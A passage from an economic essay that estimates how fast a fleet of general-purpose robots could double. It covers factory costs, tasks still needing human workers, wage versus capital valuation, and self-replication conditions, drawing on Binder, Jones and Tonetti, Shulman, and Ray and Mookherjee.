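Small errors change the doubling time greatly near this threshold. The $100,000 robot that works at 30% speed for two shifts and lasts five years has a doubling time of 17 years. If it produces 10% more than expected, the doubling time falls to 11 years, and if it produces 10% less, it rises to 43. For the best robot in the table, the same errors change the doubling time by about two weeks. The formula can therefore identify a barely adequate robot, but it can't give a useful doubling time for one.

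Factory costs act differently. Suppose that factories last ten years and make up a share s of the robot's cost. Each robot in the fleet then has to pay for g + 1/L new robots a year, and each new robot also needs its part of the additional factory capacity:

V / P = (g + 1/L) · (1 + 10 · s · g)

For a $100,000 robot that lasts five years, this gives the following doubling times.

| Output a year | Factory growth ignored | Factory share 10% | Factory share 30% |
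|---|---|---|---|
| $240,000 | 3.8 months | 8.3 months | 13 months |
| $120,000 | 8.3 months | 15 months | 23 months |
| $40,000 | 3.5 years | 4.7 years | 6.6 years |

A 10% factory share more than doubles the best robot's doubling time but lengthens the slowest one's by only about a third, because a slowly growing fleet needs few new factories. The threshold for growth stays the same, because a fleet that just replaces its losses needs no factories beyond replacements for worn-out ones, and the price of a robot already includes that cost.

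### If people still have to do one task in twenty

Even a fast, durable robot may be unable to do some of the work. As with robot arms, workers freed from other tasks can then do the ones the robots can't. Binder estimates that if people have to do one task in twenty, production can grow about twentyfold before it runs short of workers.

Twentyfold growth is 4.3 doublings, or a little over four years if output doubles annually. The number of doublings depends heavily on the share of the work robots do. Robots that do half the work allow only one doubling, while those that do 99% allow 6.6.

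In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder guesses that if we had to automate everything today, we would fail at a few percent of the tasks. The hardest include threading cables through machinery and reaching connectors that a worker can find only by touch. Many of these tasks arise in installation, maintenance and repair, which make up about 6% of the labour in his model. If 3% of the work needed people, output could grow about 33-fold, or five doublings. His estimate of a few percent is a judgement, and he says he hasn't graded the construction tasks one by one.

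The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti are much more pessimistic about growth while automation is incomplete. Their paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) treats tasks as "weak links", meaning that every task is essential and doing more of one can only partly make up for doing less of another. Total production is therefore limited even if output from the automated tasks is unlimited.

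Their model measures how easily one task can make up for another with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which they set below one. At σ = 0, tasks can't make up for each other at all, as when a car needs exactly four wheels. Suppose that all tasks matter equally, robots do 95% of them in unlimited amounts, and every worker moves to the remaining 5%. Solving their production function for this case gives a maximum output of

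20^(1/(1 − σ)) times the original

The maximum is twentyfold at σ = 0, which is exactly Binder's figure, and 400-fold at σ = 0.5. Binder's arithmetic therefore already allows for the most severe kind of weak link, and the two arguments are more compatible than they look.

If workers don't move to the remaining tasks and only the original 5% do them, output can't grow at all at σ = 0 and can grow only twentyfold at σ = 0.5. Binder expects AI to direct people through unfamiliar manual work with little training. That seems plausible for fetching and positioning parts, but less so for repairs done by touch, because a headset can't transmit what the worker feels.

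Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, and find that output per person is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been with constant growth, and 19% higher in 2060. Most of the difference between these results and annual doublings comes from how quickly machines learn new tasks. Jones and Tonetti extend the pace of automation in the United States since the mid-20th century, while a robot doubling time assumes that robots can already do nearly everything. Their simulation therefore suggests that this point may be far away. They warn that their numbers will change, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks past machines had automated.

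Their historical estimates are more relevant to a fleet of robots that can't do every task. They estimate that machines' productivity grew at least five percentage points a year faster than people's. Yet if machines had done only the tasks already automated in 1950, essentially all the growth in American business productivity (output beyond what additional labour and capital explain) up to 2023 would have disappeared. Large improvements at old tasks helped little unless machines also took on new ones. Likewise, a robot maker whose robots can't connect cables would gain little by doubling the speed at which they tighten bolts.

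Computing has already gone through something similar. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman points out that the world now does billions of times as much arithmetic as when people did it by hand, but this work isn't worth billions of times their wages, because other inputs didn't keep up. He estimates that each doubling of computing has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by about a fifth of a doubling, or about 15%. He expects this to rise to a full doubling or more as AI becomes able to do more of the tasks.

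Binder thinks people will probably have automated the final tasks by the time output has grown twentyfold. AI engineers who have millions of robots to experiment with could make a lot of progress in four years, but those tasks will be the ones that have already resisted the most effort. If robots can do 95% of the work of making robots, factories and their inputs, his argument is strong for the first three or four doublings. If they can do only 60%, there would be too few people to do the rest after little more than one doubling.

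### What a wage measures

The payback estimates value a robot's work at what a person would earn for it, but earnings depend on much more than physical ability. Shulman told Patel that the average income worldwide is around $10,000 a year, while skilled workers in rich countries earn more than $100,000. A fleet of $100,000 robots that each do the work of six people and last five years would double in 1.7 years at the lower figure and in six weeks at the higher one. Some of the difference in pay reflects skill, which AI could supply. Much of the rest reflects the machines, roads and suppliers around the worker, which the robot doesn't provide.

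If about half of the $2.6 trillion of value added in American manufacturing goes to labour, Davidson and Hadshar's data imply that manufacturers own roughly $4.15 of plant and equipment for every dollar they pay in annual wages. At that ratio, a job paying $40,000 a year comes with about $166,000 of plant and equipment, which is more than the robot itself costs.

An additional robot without this equipment produces much less than a worker's wage. In a standard model of production where labour earns half the income (a Cobb-Douglas function), quadrupling the hours worked with the same machines halves the value of an additional hour. A robot that produced $240,000 of output would then produce $120,000, and its doubling time would rise from 3.8 months to 8.3. Valuing a large fleet's work at today's wage therefore underestimates the doubling time.

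Buying equipment for each robot avoids the loss but adds to the cost. It also adds to output, since machines earn a return as well as workers. A $100,000 robot working three shifts a day at human speed in a $166,000 workplace would produce $240,000 of value added a year, half of it labour's share. Ignoring wear, the robot and workplace together could double in about nine months, compared with seven for the robot alone. The simple payback time is most misleading when the robot is very cheap. For a $30,000 robot, including the workplace raises the doubling time from two months to nearly seven.

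### Financial and physical returns

Shulman uses the payback time in dollars only as a first step towards estimating the physical return, which is how much new equipment a robot's work can make. He then removes the labour costs that would no longer apply and asks what capital, raw materials and robot time are still needed.

Using robots instead of people to build new robots doesn't shorten the doubling time if robots' work sells for the same hourly rate as human work. Suppose that half of the $100,000 robot's cost pays for human work at $30 an hour, or about 1,670 hours. If robots do this work instead, their owners save $50,000 in wages but give up the $50,000 they could have earned by selling those hours. Each new robot therefore still costs them $100,000, including the forgone income.

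Where AI can do the thinking at almost no cost, it saves money without using up the robots' hours. Leaving out this saving makes the estimated doubling time too long, so Davidson and Hadshar are right to count it. But an estimate that also treats the robots' manual work as free, while valuing every hour they sell at $30, counts the same hours twice.

As robots multiply, an hour of work should become less valuable, whether a person or a robot does it. This lowers all of a robot's earnings but only part of its cost. The table assumes that the other $50,000, for things such as scarce ores and the use of machines, stays the same, and that the robot works 8,000 hours a year for five years.

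| Value of an hour's work | Output a year | Cost of a robot | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $240,000 | $100,000 | 3.8 months |
| $15 | $120,000 | $75,000 | 5.9 months |
| $3 | $24,000 | $55,000 | 2.9 years |

If the cost of a robot came entirely from labour, it would fall as fast as the robot's earnings, and the doubling time would stay at 3.8 months. If $50,000 of the cost is not labour, the fleet's growth slows and stops when an hour of work is worth about $1.30. So a calculation that uses today's wages and prices underestimates the doubling time of a large fleet, unless robots can also make the machines and materials cheaper. The error should be small for the first few thousand robots, which would hardly affect wages.

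This problem affects Binder's model less, even though its tables are in dollars. If steel became twice as expensive, the dollar value of the steel in a car and the dollar output of the mills would both double, and the maximum growth rate would stay the same. Binder uses wages mainly to count workers. If an industry pays its workers twice as much, the model assigns it twice as many robots as it needs and slightly underestimates growth. The model still depends on prices where an industry makes several products, because the tables average them together.

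### When robots can replace themselves

Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, formalize the requirement that robots produce more than they use up as a self-replication condition. If it holds, robot production becomes fully automated once machines are cheap enough relative to the cost of the work. The price of a robot's services then can't rise indefinitely relative to the cost of renting machines.

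A simplified version shows why. Measure prices in units of machine rental, and suppose that supplying one hour of robot work takes k units of machine time and a hours of other robots' work. The price p of the hour has to cover both:

p = k + a · p, so p = k / (1 − a)

If a is below one, robots supply more work than they use up, and their price doesn't depend on human wages. If a is one or more, robots can't pay for themselves at any price. The example robot easily supplies enough labour, though machine time is harder to supply. The robot takes about 1,670 hours of work to make and supplies 40,000 hours over its life, so a is about 0.04.

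If making a robot still takes some human labour, its price includes wages and rises with them. Ray and Mookherjee identify this as one way workers could keep a lasting share of income. If robots can be made without human labour, and enough households are patient enough to save, the economy in their model grows indefinitely without any new technology. Automation can still be gradual, and wages can keep rising even as labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. The speed of growth depends on how much machine time each robot needs and how fast the machines can be copied.

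Those machines might not be humanoids. *Toward deep automation*, an essay on automated manufacturing, compares a general-purpose robot with a device that performs a single motion. If the device costs a hundredth as much and works ten times as fast, it does a thousand times as much work for the same money. Flexible robots would mostly assemble and set up such devices, work that is needed much less often than production.

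Valuing a robot's time at the wage of the worker it replaces could greatly understate what it adds, making the estimated doubling time too long. A robot that spends a week building a fast machine might add more output than one that spends a year doing that machine's job. But machines that perform one motion a thousand times faster wouldn't make the whole economy double a thousand times as fast, because they still need metal, electricity and a building to work in.
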